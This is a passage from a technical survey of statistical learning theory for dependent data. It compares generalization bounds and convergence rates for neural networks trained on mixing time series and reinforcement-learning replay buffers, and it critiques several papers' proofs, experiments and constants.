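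Ziemann and Tu also allow mixing slower than exponential, but not as slow as they state. They let ‖Γ‖² grow like n^b for some b < 1 and say this corresponds to φ(k) of order k^(−(1−b)). But the entries of Γ scale with the square root of φ(k), so if φ(k) = k^(−q) with q < 2, ‖Γ‖² grows like n^(2−q). This is slower than n only if q > 1, so the theorem does not cover long-range dependence.

If a class is assumed only to be bounded, hypercontractivity holds only with α = 1, so dependence stays in the leading term. A function that equals 1 on a region of probability p and 0 elsewhere has E[D⁴] = E[D²] = p, so no larger α works for all p. These are also the functions for which missing a rare region is a serious problem.

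### Noise that is correlated over time

In *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, Ziemann and colleagues drop the martingale assumption and return to blocks. For β-mixing data and the squared error, let W_t be the error of the best predictor in the class, and let V be the largest long-run variance of

W_t·D_t / √E[D²]

over differences D at the distance from the best predictor that matters for the rate. Suppose, for example, that W_t has variance 1 and correlation 0.9^k at lag k, and is independent of the inputs.

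| Difference D | Long-run variance |
|---|---|
| Mean zero, independent inputs | 1 |
| Mean zero, correlation 0.9^k | 9.5 |
| Constant | 19 |

A network can shift all its predictions by changing its output bias, so V is 19 here. This is well above 1, its value under martingale noise, but below the block length, which is 115 for a million observations with the mixing coefficients of the good and bad spells. In the worst chains of Bresler and colleagues, V has to be of order τ·σ², which is consistent with their lower bound. By the central limit theorem, no smaller variance could replace V in general.

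The rate follows from a critical radius r, the distance at which the random error no longer exceeds the distance itself. Up to constants it solves

r² = √(V/n) · γ₂(r)

where γ₂(r) is Talagrand's functional for the differences at distance r. With d parameters, γ₂(r) is about r·√d, which gives r² = V·d/n. If the entropy grows like u^(−a) with a < 2, then γ₂(r) is of order r^(1−a/2) and r² is of order (V/n)^(2/(2+a)). Both are fast rates with n/V as the effective sample size.

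Blocking multiplies the range term of Bernstein's inequality by the block length k, and this is what the earlier fast-rate argument could not avoid. Ziemann and colleagues use the fact that in many classes two predictors that are close on average are also close everywhere. For bounded predictors the condition is

largest |D| ≤ L·(E[D²])^(η/2)

for some η between 0 and 1. They call such a class weakly sub-Gaussian, and for unbounded predictors they replace the largest value with a bound on all the moments. At distance r, the range term is now of order k·L·r^η·E/n, where E is the entropy, compared with V·E/n for the main term. It is negligible once k·L·r^η is below V. For d parameters this means

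n ≥ V·d·(k·L/V)^(2/η)

apart from constants. With d = 20, V = 1, L = 2 and the mixing coefficients of the good and bad spells, the burn-in is about 1.1 million observations for η = 1 and 10^12 for η = 1/2.

For functions of smoothness s in d inputs, a bump of height h must be about h^(1/s) wide. Its mean square is then of order h^(2+d/s), which gives η = 2s/(2s + d), provided the input density is bounded above and away from zero. The burn-in also involves a stronger measure of complexity than γ₂. For the full class of smooth functions, this measure is finite only if s exceeds about 1.37·d, which is about 33 for the demand forecaster's 24 inputs.

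### Do network classes meet the conditions?

The theorem of Ziemann and colleagues requires the class to be convex or realizable. Realizable here means that the class contains the conditional mean of Y_t given X_t, though the errors may still be correlated over time. Without either property, empirical risk minimisation can fail even on independent data. In the earlier example with zeros and ones, if ones are more likely by a margin of only order 1/√n, the probability that training selects the wrong constant does not shrink as n grows. The squared distance between the wrong constant and the best one is 1.

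The class H(L, N, B, F, S) is not convex, since the average of two networks with S non-zero weights can need about 2S. It is also not realizable in general, because a network only approximates a smooth target. Ziemann and colleagues mention a remedy, Audibert's star estimator, which first trains a predictor and then minimises the empirical risk over mixtures of that predictor with one other member of the class. The guarantee is then for excess risk instead of squared distance.

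The approximation error itself adds little to V. If it is at most e everywhere and the rest of the noise is a martingale difference sequence with variance 1, V is at most (1 + e·√k)², which is 1.8 for e = 0.032 and k = 115.

The weakly sub-Gaussian condition is the harder one. A network with Lipschitz constant Λ can have a spike of height 1 and width about 1/Λ. The bump calculation with s = 1 gives η = 2/(2 + d) and L of order Λ^(d/(d+2)), so a fixed class satisfies the condition if the input density is regular. But the burn-in then contains the factor k^(d+2)·Λ^d. With 24 inputs and k = 115, k^(d+2) alone exceeds 10^50. For Kengne's growing classes, the available bound on Λ eventually exceeds every power of n, so this argument doesn't guarantee that the burn-in ever ends.

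The condition also holds if outputs change smoothly with the weights, rather than the inputs, and a network close to the best predictor on average has weights close to those of some best network. Ziemann and colleagues note that the second assumption is fairly generic. However, its constants and the burn-in are usually unknown.

### When complexity outweighs dependence

These results all limit how much error dependence adds when the error would be small without it. If a class is so large that learning is slow even with independent data, long-range dependence may not change the rate. In the bound by Deb and Mukherjee described earlier, if β(k) is of order k^(−q) with q < 1 and the entropy at radius u is of order u^(−a), the rate is n^(−q/(1+q)) for a < (1 + q)/q and n^(−1/a) for a > (1 + q)/q.

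Functions of four inputs with bounded slopes have a = 4. At q = 0.5 the threshold is 3, so the rate is n^(−1/4), the same as for independent data. At q = 0.25 the threshold is 5 and the rate drops to n^(−1/5). With a million observations, the rates are 0.032 and 0.063, ignoring constants. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data in the first case and 32 times in the second.

The proof lets the block length depend on the radius. At radius u, replacing blocks of length k with independent ones adds an error of order β(k), and the complexity of the class adds another of order k·u^(−a)/n. Balancing the two gives k = (n·u^a)^(1/(1+q)). Dependence inflates the variance by a factor of about k^(1−q), so each radius contributes about u·√(k^(1−q)·u^(−a)/n) to the gap.

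| Radius u | Block length, q = 0.5 | Contribution | Block length, q = 0.25 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 63,000 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.022 | 40 | 0.040 |
| 0.032 | 1 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.032 |

At the smallest radius, the entropy equals n and each block is a single observation, so dependence has no effect. This radius contributes the most when q = 0.5, but when q = 0.25 the largest radius contributes the most, and neighbouring observations cannot count as independent at that radius.

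The effect appears in some familiar problems. For least squares over bounded convex functions of six inputs on a polytope, Deb and Mukherjee obtain an excess risk of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, whenever q exceeds 1/2 (their theorem leaves out q = 1). This is also the best rate the least-squares estimator can reach on independent data.

Their theorem for deep networks does not show the same effect. It assumes that both β(k) and ρ(k) are at most of order k^(−g). β-mixing is needed to couple blocks, and ρ-mixing to keep the variance of a loss difference proportional to its second moment. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) combines the two coefficients for the same reasons. For bounded noise and fully connected networks of fixed depth and growing width, the excess risk is of order

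n^(−2s/(2s·(1+g)/g + d))

up to logarithms. With s = 2 and d = 4 the exponent is 1/4 for g = 0.5, 1/3 for g = 1 and 2/5 for g = 2, compared with 1/2 for independent data. The entropy of these networks grows only logarithmically as the radius shrinks, so the small radii never dominate as they do for a = 4. For a related theorem on additive models, Deb and Mukherjee leave open whether the factor (1 + g)/g is necessary.

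### Does slow mixing cost a power of n?

Under β-mixing alone, the effective sample size can be smaller than n by a factor that is a power of n. Suppose the data consist of independent runs whose length J equals j with probability proportional to j^(−(q+2)), and every observation in a run has the value J. Then β(k) is of order k^(−q). Values of at least n^(1/(q+1)) have a total probability of order n^(−q/(q+1)), but they occur in about one run per sample on average, so a sample often contains none. If the target is either 0 on all these values or 1 on all of them, no method can tell which from such a sample. The worst-case excess risk is therefore at least of order n^(−q/(q+1)), even with two candidate functions and no noise.

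This series has ρ(k) = 1 for every k, so it does not show that Deb and Mukherjee's exponent is necessary under their stronger condition. For simple classes they obtain the rate n^(−g/(g+1)), up to logarithms. In linear regression with bounded inputs and bounded martingale noise, Ziemann and colleagues' theorem gives the rate d/n under β-mixing alone if q > 1. The burn-in is of order k²·d, which then grows more slowly than n. At g = q = 2, the first rate is n^(−2/3) and the second is n^(−1).

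By contrast, for strongly mixing data with subexponential α(k), of order exp(−c·k^r), Kengne and Wade use an effective sample size of n^(r/(r+1)), which comes largely from the inequality of Modha and Masry. That inequality uses blocks of length k, with k large enough that the remaining dependence, exp(−c·k^r), is as small as exp(−n/k), the smallest probability that Bernstein's inequality gives for n/k blocks. Solving for k gives n^(1/(r+1)), and so n^(r/(r+1)) blocks, but a learning bound rarely needs probabilities as small as exp(−n/k).

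If the data are also β-mixing at this rate, the mixing term enters once for the whole class and only has to stay below δ, so blocks of length about (log n)^(1/r) are enough. For β(k) = exp(−√k), a million observations and δ = 0.05, the block length k is 141, which gives about 7,100 blocks, compared with n^(r/(r+1)) = 100. The example with runs is consistent with this smaller reduction in effective sample size. If long runs have probabilities like exp(−j^r), the same argument gives a lower bound of order only (log n)^(1/r)/n.

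The answer is less clear for α-mixing without β-mixing. A union bound over a large class then does need very small probabilities, because each centre of the cover has its own mixing error. The inequality of Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio for subexponential mixing then has a range term of order E^(1/r)/n. With the variance condition, s = 2, d = 4 and r = 1/2, it gives the rate n^(−1/3). The effective sample size n^(r/(r+1)) gives n^(−1/6), and blocking under β-mixing gives n^(−1/2) up to logarithms. So at least half of the gap between the exponents 1/6 and 1/2 is due to the inequality behind the effective sample size, and none of these works settles whether the rest is avoidable.

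### Using the largest loss instead of the average

A different way to deal with slow mixing is to give up the empirical risk. Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, bounds the risk by the largest loss on the sample plus a term for how far new data lie from old data. Let Z_t be the pair (X_t, Y_t), and suppose that the losses lie between 0 and M and have Lipschitz constant at most Λ. For any lag τ, the stated bound on the risk is the sum of

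- the largest loss on the first n − τ observations
- 2Λ times the average distance from Z_t to the nearest observation at least τ steps earlier
- M·φ(τ)
- Λ·diam·e·ln(1/δ)/(n − τ), where diam is the largest distance between two possible observations

Z_t behaves like a fresh observation given everything up to time t − τ, apart from an error of φ(τ). Its loss is at most the loss at the nearest observation up to that time plus Λ times the distance between them. The bound holds for all these losses at once without a covering number, and the lag τ seems to enter only additively.

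The last step of the proof has a gap, though. It uses a martingale inequality that involves the expected distance given all earlier observations, but substitutes the expectation given only those at least τ steps back. The two agree only for τ = 1. The repeated-observation series shows that the bound itself can fail. Let independent values, equal to 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, each occur 20 times in a row, and let the loss be the value itself. With n = 1,000, τ = 20 and δ = 0.05, all observations are 0 with probability about 0.60. The first three terms of the bound are then zero and the last is 0.0083, so the bound is below the risk of 0.01.

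Applying the martingale inequality separately to every τ-th observation repairs the proof and multiplies the last term by τ, up to a logarithm. The mixing time then reappears as a factor, but in a term of order 1/n that does not contain the entropy of the class. For a large class, the resulting bound can still be considerably better than the one from blocking.

The method suits data with few degrees of freedom and almost no noise. Maurer tests it on images of rotated objects, for which the average distance falls quickly as the sample grows. In 24 dimensions, nearest neighbours are usually far away, and a single badly predicted hour makes the maximum loss high. The theorem allows a small fraction of outliers to be excluded, but this loosens the bound somewhat. Another version replaces the global Lipschitz constant with the steepness of the loss near the observed points, which could help with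 networks that are steep only away from those points.

The distances fall faster when the series returns sooner to places it has visited, and it can do so much faster than it mixes. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* gives the example of a rotation on a cycle. Suppose a process moves through 24 states in order, except that at each step it stays where it is with probability 0.001. Its correlations can take about 29,000 steps to fall by a factor of e, yet it almost always visits every state within the first 25 steps. If the loss depends only on the state and is zero throughout a sample that visits every state, the risk is exactly zero.

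## Do the bounds cover networks as they are trained and data as they occur?

Most of the theorems so far concern the network with the smallest empirical risk in a class with few non-zero weights. They also assume a bounded loss, a stationary series and a known rate of mixing. In practice, people run gradient descent on networks that often have more weights than there are observations. Their data can contain extreme values and drift over time, and they do not know the mixing coefficients.

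A uniform bound partly covers trained networks, because it holds for every network in the class, not only the exact minimiser of the empirical risk. If the empirical risk of the trained network is within x of the smallest in the class, the bound on its excess risk grows by at most x. It is harder to show that gradient descent makes x small and keeps the network in a class of moderate entropy.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

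In *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) prove such a result for squared error and exponentially β-mixing data. Their predictor is a weighted sum of K small networks that share no weights and use the logistic activation 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The weights of the sum start at zero, and all other weights at random values. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight, using the whole sample at each step. The final predictor cuts its outputs off at a multiple of log n.

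If the target has smoothness s in d inputs, the expected squared distance between predictor and target is at most a constant times

n^(−2s/(2s+d) + ε)

for any ε > 0, where the constant depends on ε. Apart from ε, this is the minimax rate for independent data. The outputs Y_t may be unbounded if they have Gaussian-like tails, and the rate also holds if β(k) decays like exp(−c·k^δ) for some δ between 0 and 1. The mixing rate matters only in the proof, so the training does not require it, but the range of the random initial weights depends on s and d.

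If all inputs lie on a surface of dimension d*, then d* replaces d in the rate. For s = 2 and 24-dimensional inputs on a three-dimensional surface, the exponent improves from 1/7 to 4/7. Images of a rotating object could meet this condition. The demand forecaster's inputs do not meet it if every hour adds new continuous noise, because the windows of 24 values then spread out in all 24 dimensions.

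The proof relies mainly on the random initial weights. An approximation theorem gives an ideal network that, like the trained one, is a sum of small networks. If K is large enough, the random initialization almost certainly contains close matches for all of the ideal network's small networks, so gradient descent only needs to fit their weights in the sum. It can do this because the squared error is a convex function of those weights.

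The ideal weights must also lie close to the starting point, where the predictor is nearly linear in all its weights. Many copies of each small network make this possible. If a small network should have weight a in the sum, N copies can each have weight a/N. The squared distance from the starting value of zero then falls from a² to N·(a/N)² = a²/N.

Relying on random matches requires an enormous K. For s = d = 1, each small network has 32 inner weights, which start in a range of width about n^(1/3). Each weight must start within about n^(−2.8) of its ideal value, so a match has probability about n^(−101). The theorem requires K to grow faster than n^106, and the number of gradient steps is of order K^(3/2)/log n, or roughly n^159. For s = 2 and d = 4, the formula for K gives an exponent of 190,175. These numbers are polynomial in n, but with a thousand observations n^106 is 10^318.

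### Complexity with more weights than observations

With so many weights, an entropy bound that depends on their number is useless. Kohler and colleagues instead use the smoothness of the network. They show that the weights move only a bounded distance during training. The logistic function has derivatives of every order, so limits on the weights also limit the derivatives of the whole network.

To turn this into an entropy bound, we choose an order j and divide the input space into small cubes. In each cube, a polynomial of degree j − 1 approximates the network with an error of at most a constant times the j-th derivative times the j-th power of the cube's side. The entropy bound is the number of cubes times a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on j. K multiplies the derivative, so keeping the same error takes only K^(d/j) times as many cubes. A large enough j keeps this factor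 below any given power of n.

The main remaining factor comes from the input weights, whose size is of order n^(1/(2s+d))·log n. Weights of this size give about n^(d/(2s+d)) cubes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For s = 2, d = 4 and a million observations, this is 1,000 cubes, the same as the number of non-zero weights in the best sparse network.

The constants are again far too large for practical use. For ε = 0.1 in this example, j must be at least 15 million, and each polynomial then has about 2 × 10^27 coefficients. The theorem shows one way a network with more weights than observations can have moderate complexity, but it does not apply at any realistic sample size.

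It also leaves out the learning of useful intermediate features, because the relevant inner weights stay near their starting values. Kohler and colleagues say it is unknown, even for independent data, whether gradient descent reaches the faster rates for targets built from functions of a few variables each without exponentially many weights or steps. The earlier rate of n^(−4/5) when demand is a sum of 24 separate effects therefore depends on exact minimisation.

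### Comparing series at equal effective sample size

Limiting the size of the weights is another way to avoid counting them. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025) do this in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* for temporal convolutional networks, which apply the same short filters at every position of the input window. Each filter output depends only on current and earlier values.

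In each layer, add up the Euclidean norms of all filters, and let P be the product of these sums over the D layers. Keep one observation in every a, which leaves m of them. For losses between 0 and 1, inputs of length at most b and filters that span w time steps, the stated bound on the gap is

8√2 · K_ℓ·P·b·√( D·ln(2w) / m ) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

for all networks in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ − (m − 1)·β(a). Here the empirical risk is the average over the m kept observations, whereas training uses all n. Using all a interleaved subsequences, as Barrera and Gobet do, covers the full empirical risk but raises the mixing term to about n·β(a) and adds ln a to ln(2/δ).

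Gahtan and Bronstein experiment with Gaussian autoregressions, Y_t = ρ·Y_{t−1} + noise, with ρ from 0.2 to 0.8. They choose the length n of each series so that n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), the effective sample size for estimating its mean, is the same for every ρ. They train 288 networks with two to eight layers to predict the next value from the previous 32, and measure the test error minus the training error.

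At an effective sample size of 2,000, this difference averages 0.074 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.018 for ρ = 0.8, which is 76% lower. Gahtan and Bronstein conclude that stronger dependence can improve generalisation when the amount of information is equal. But for predicting the next value, the series with ρ = 0.8 contains more information, because it has 18,000 values and the series with ρ = 0.2 has 3,000. The noise in each new value is independent of the past, so the amount of information for this task depends on the raw number of observations, as in the results of Ziemann and Tu. A difference proportional to 1/n would be six times smaller in the longer series, and the measured difference is about four times smaller.

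The rate at which the gaps shrink also fits this explanation. The fitted curves fall as the effective sample size to the power −1.21 for ρ = 0.2 and −0.89 for ρ = 0.8. Both rates are close to the fast rate 1/n for a fixed number of parameters and much faster than n^(−1/2).

However, the evidence is weaker than the paper reports. Each average comes from 12 runs, with standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.036. These figures give a p-value of about 0.045 and an effect size of 0.9, whereas the paper reports p < 0.001 and an effect size of 1.5. Training also stopped when the test error no longer improved, so the network was selected partly on the test data and the measured gaps may be too small.

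On electrocardiograms, where the strength of dependence is unknown, the gap fell as n^(−0.79) and grew roughly in proportion to depth. In the autoregressions, depth had a weaker and less regular effect. The factor √D in the bound therefore does not describe either experiment well.

### Errors with heavy tails

With the squared error, a single extreme value can dominate the empirical risk. Kengne and Wade (2024), in *Robust deep learning from weakly dependent data*, use the absolute and Huber losses and assume only that E|Y|^r is finite for some r > 1. For data with α(k) of order exp(−c·k^γ), they again use an effective sample size m of order n^(γ/(γ+1)), and they cut Y off at a level of order m^(1/r). The resulting bound on the excess risk is of order

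m^(−(s/(s+d))·(1 − 1/r))

times about three logarithms. With r = 2, the exponent is half as large as for data with moments of every order. For s = 2 and d = 4, it falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

This loss seems avoidable. The excess risk depends only on the difference between the losses of h and h_opt at the same Y, and for the absolute loss this difference is at most |h(X) − h_opt(X)|, however extreme Y is. If both predictors stay between −F and F, the difference is at most 2F, so the inequalities for bounded variables apply without any cut-off. The argument also covers Cauchy errors, which Kengne and Wade list among their applications although such errors have no mean and violate the condition r > 1.

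The proof of the exponent s/(s+d) again needs the variance condition. Student's t errors satisfy it if the predictors are bounded, because the density of the errors is positive near the median.

For ψ-weakly dependent data, the theorem requires very smooth targets. If dependence decays exponentially (μ = 1) and Y has moments of every order, the exponent is 2/5 and the smoothness s must exceed 4d, where d is the number of inputs. With 24 inputs, s must exceed 96.

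Kengne and Wade also simulate two nonlinear autoregressions, one with a threshold and one with an exponential term. The errors are either normal or follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. The networks have two hidden layers of 100 units, so a network with three inputs has 10,601 parameters, for at most 1,000 observations. The excess risk, estimated over 100 repetitions, falls as n grows from 250 to 1,000. Networks trained with the absolute or Huber loss predict better than those trained with the squared error, and their advantage is larger for the t errors.

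The root mean squared prediction error is a poor measure for the t errors because its expected square is infinite and a few extreme values determine it. The mean absolute error avoids this problem and gives the same ranking. The advantage under normal errors is more surprising, since least squares is efficient for a linear model with such noise. This advantage may come from how these large networks overfit during training, which the theorem does not describe. The inputs of these autoregressions are also unbounded, whereas the paper's applications treat a compact input space.

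### Data whose distribution changes

If the distribution of the data changes over time, the empirical risk is no longer unbiased. Do, Nguyen and Ho (2023), in *A Generalization Bound of Deep Neural Networks for Dependent Data*, consider φ-mixing series in which the distribution of the i-th pair approaches that of the test data. Let μ_i be the total variation distance between the two. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss at time i differs from the risk by at most μ_i, so drift adds at most

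(μ_1 + … + μ_n)/n

to the bound. This term is small when the series merely starts in an unusual state. If the chain of good and bad spells starts in a good one, μ_i is 0.9^i/2, and with 10,000 observations the average is 0.00045. A lasting trend is different. If demand keeps growing, old data never approach the distribution of future data, and the term need not shrink.

The rest of the theorem relies on a step that is not justified for dependent data. It bounds the largest gap between empirical and expected risk in the class by twice the Rademacher complexity, which attaches an independent random sign to each observation. This step is valid for independent data because swapping an observation with an independent copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. When the data are dependent, swapping some observations but not their neighbours changes it.

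A series with repeated values is a counterexample. Suppose the values are drawn independently from a continuous distribution and each is repeated 20 times in a row. Suppose also that, for every finite set of values, the class contains a predictor that is right on that set and wrong everywhere else. The predictor that is right only on the observed values has empirical risk 0 and risk 1. With a million observations and δ = 0.05, the theorem's complexity term is 0.18 and its confidence term is 0.16, so the theorem would limit this predictor's risk to about 0.34. The 20 random signs within a run largely cancel, which makes the complexity look much smaller than it is.

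For neural networks, Do and colleagues assume that μ_i is of order i^(−1/2) and φ(k) is of order 1/k, and they state a rate of n^(−1/2) up to logarithms. The complexity term depends on the norms of the weight matrices rather than the number of weights. Blocking can replace the faulty step, but under this assumption on φ it leaves only about √n blocks, so the complexity term is of order n^(−1/4). Applying Bernstein's inequality to the blocks would restore the n^(−1/2) rate for a fixed class, again up to logarithms, but the bound would use a covering number that is valid for all inputs.

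### Data collected by a learning agent

Reinforcement learning produces dependent data because an agent's next state depends on its current state and action. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the value of each action in each state. This value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away weighted by γ^t for some γ < 1. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer. Each update draws a batch of n stored steps and fits the network to the observed reward plus γ times the estimated value of the best next action.

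Earlier theory treats these batches as independent. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, assume instead that they are τ-mixing at an exponential rate. The τ-mixing coefficient is

τ(k) = E[ sup_h |E[h(Z_k) given the past up to time 0] − E[h(Z_k)]| ]

where h runs over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. It measures how far probability mass has to move, on average, to turn the forecast for time k into the long-run distribution. The process of binary digits has β(k) = 1 for every k but τ(k) = 2^(−k)/3, so τ-mixing includes series that forget without being β-mixing.

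A batch inherits the exponential rate from the agent's trajectory if it contains no duplicates and keeps the original order, because sampling can then only increase the time between two observations. The standard method draws with replacement in random order, so it does not meet these conditions. Drawing without replacement and then sorting the batch into its original order meets them, as does drawing contiguous blocks.

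The error in the estimated action values is then of order n^(−s/(2s+2d)), up to logarithms, compared with n^(−s/(2s+d)) for independent batches. (For composition targets, s and d describe the component that is hardest to estimate.) With s = 2 and d = 4, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, rather than 16.

Halgryn and colleagues attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, but in their proof the effective sample size is of order n/log n, which slows the rate only by a logarithmic factor. The loss of a power of n comes from the entropy E, which enters their bound on the squared error as E²·log n/n, whereas the corresponding term for independent data is of order E/n. They give no matching lower bound, so the result does not show that dependence makes deep Q-learning slower by a power of n.

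There is also reason to expect a better rate when the trajectory is exponentially β-mixing. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the noise in each regression has mean zero given the past if the network that supplies the next action's value was fixed beforehand. Under such conditions, Kurisu and colleagues obtain the same exponent as for independent data.

The theorem also requires the noise to be independent of the state and action, which generally fails if some actions are riskier than others. The trajectory must be stationary too, but the agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

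### Can the strength of dependence be estimated from one series?

We can estimate the inflation factor from the data if we know enough about the structure of the dependence, for example that losses follow a two-state chain like the good and bad spells. With a switching probability of 0.05, 10,000 observations contain about 500 changes of state, so we can estimate that probability with a standard error of about 0.002. A range of two standard errors on either side corresponds to inflation factors between about 17 and 21, around the true value of 19.

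Without such structure, no calculation from the sample can give a reliable upper bound on the mixing coefficients. Suppose demand follows one of two clearly different regimes and switches between them with probability 1/(100n) each hour. A sample of n hours contains no switch with probability 0.99, so it looks like a series with a single regime. But β(k) is about 1/2 for every k up to n, because the present regime almost determines the future one. The risk over both regimes can also differ greatly from the risk on the sample.

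Estimates of mixing coefficients therefore rely on assumptions that rule out these hidden regimes. Geometric ergodicity, assumed for the Markov processes mentioned earlier, is one example. Any such assumption has to limit how slowly the series can mix, and the sample alone cannot confirm that the limit holds.

Halgryn and colleagues measure dependence in three standard test environments, CartPole, FrozenLake and LunarLander, by comparing the distribution of later observations after similar short histories with the overall distribution. Dependence along the trajectories fades fairly quickly in FrozenLake and LunarLander but much more slowly in CartPole. In batches drawn as contiguous blocks, dependence falls approximately exponentially in all three.

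They describe this statistic as a proxy for τ(k) rather than a direct estimate. A short history can miss dependence on the more distant past, which makes the proxy too small. Sampling noise makes two empirical distributions differ even when the data are independent, which makes the proxy too large. The measurements are evidence against treating the data as independent, but they cannot provide the constant needed for a numerical bound.

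### Are the bounds small enough to use?

A bound is informative only if it is below the largest possible error. The table shows the values of three of the bounds at a million observations.

| Bound | Values used | Largest possible error | Bound | n needed to fall below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gahtan and Bronstein | D = 4, P = 9 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 million |
| Gahtan and Bronstein | D = 4, P = 205 | 1 | 114 | 19 billion |
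| Kengne and Wade | s = 2, d = 4, all moments finite | 1 | 29 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Halgryn and colleagues | s = 2, d = 4, γ = 0.99 | 200 | 3,700 | 6 × 10^14 |

The first two rows use the published constant 8√2, the autoregression with ρ = 0.8, δ = 0.05, and outputs and values within three standard deviations of zero. Gaussian inputs have no strict limit, so b is the typical input length, as in the paper. P = 9 is enough for a hand-built network that outputs the best prediction, 0.8·Y_{t−1}. P = 205 is the value at depth 4 on the line that Gahtan and Bronstein fit to their norm measure for networks trained on electrocardiograms.

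With the experiment's 18,000 observations, the bound is 34 for P = 9. Even P = 1, which would require the norms of the 32 filters in a layer to average about 0.03, would give a bound of 4.0. That is about 100 on the scale of the squared error, while the measured gap on that scale was 0.018.

The third row uses the theorem for strongly mixing data with c = γ = K_ℓ = 1, where γ is the mixing exponent. A million observations then have an effective sample size of 353, and the factor (log 353)³ alone is about 200. The theorem also holds only above a minimum sample size. In the last row, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and all unspecified constants are one. Most of the bound's size comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. In this row n is the size of a single batch, not the length of the whole series as in the other rows.

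Kohler and colleagues do not give values for the constants in their rate, so their bound does not yield a comparable number. The earlier calculation for a network with only two possible inputs did give an informative bound.

For one trained network, testing on a held-out part of the series gives a much smaller bound. Because the network is fixed before the test data are used, the bound needs no covering number and does not depend on how the network was trained. For the good and bad spells, a gap of 50 observations between the training and test data makes the test data nearly independent of the network and adds only β(50) = 0.0026 to the failure probability. With 2,000 test observations and δ = 0.05, Paulin's inequality for reversible chains gives a width of 0.16. This still requires a stationary series with a known spectral gap, and the test data must not be used in training or to decide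 when to stop it.
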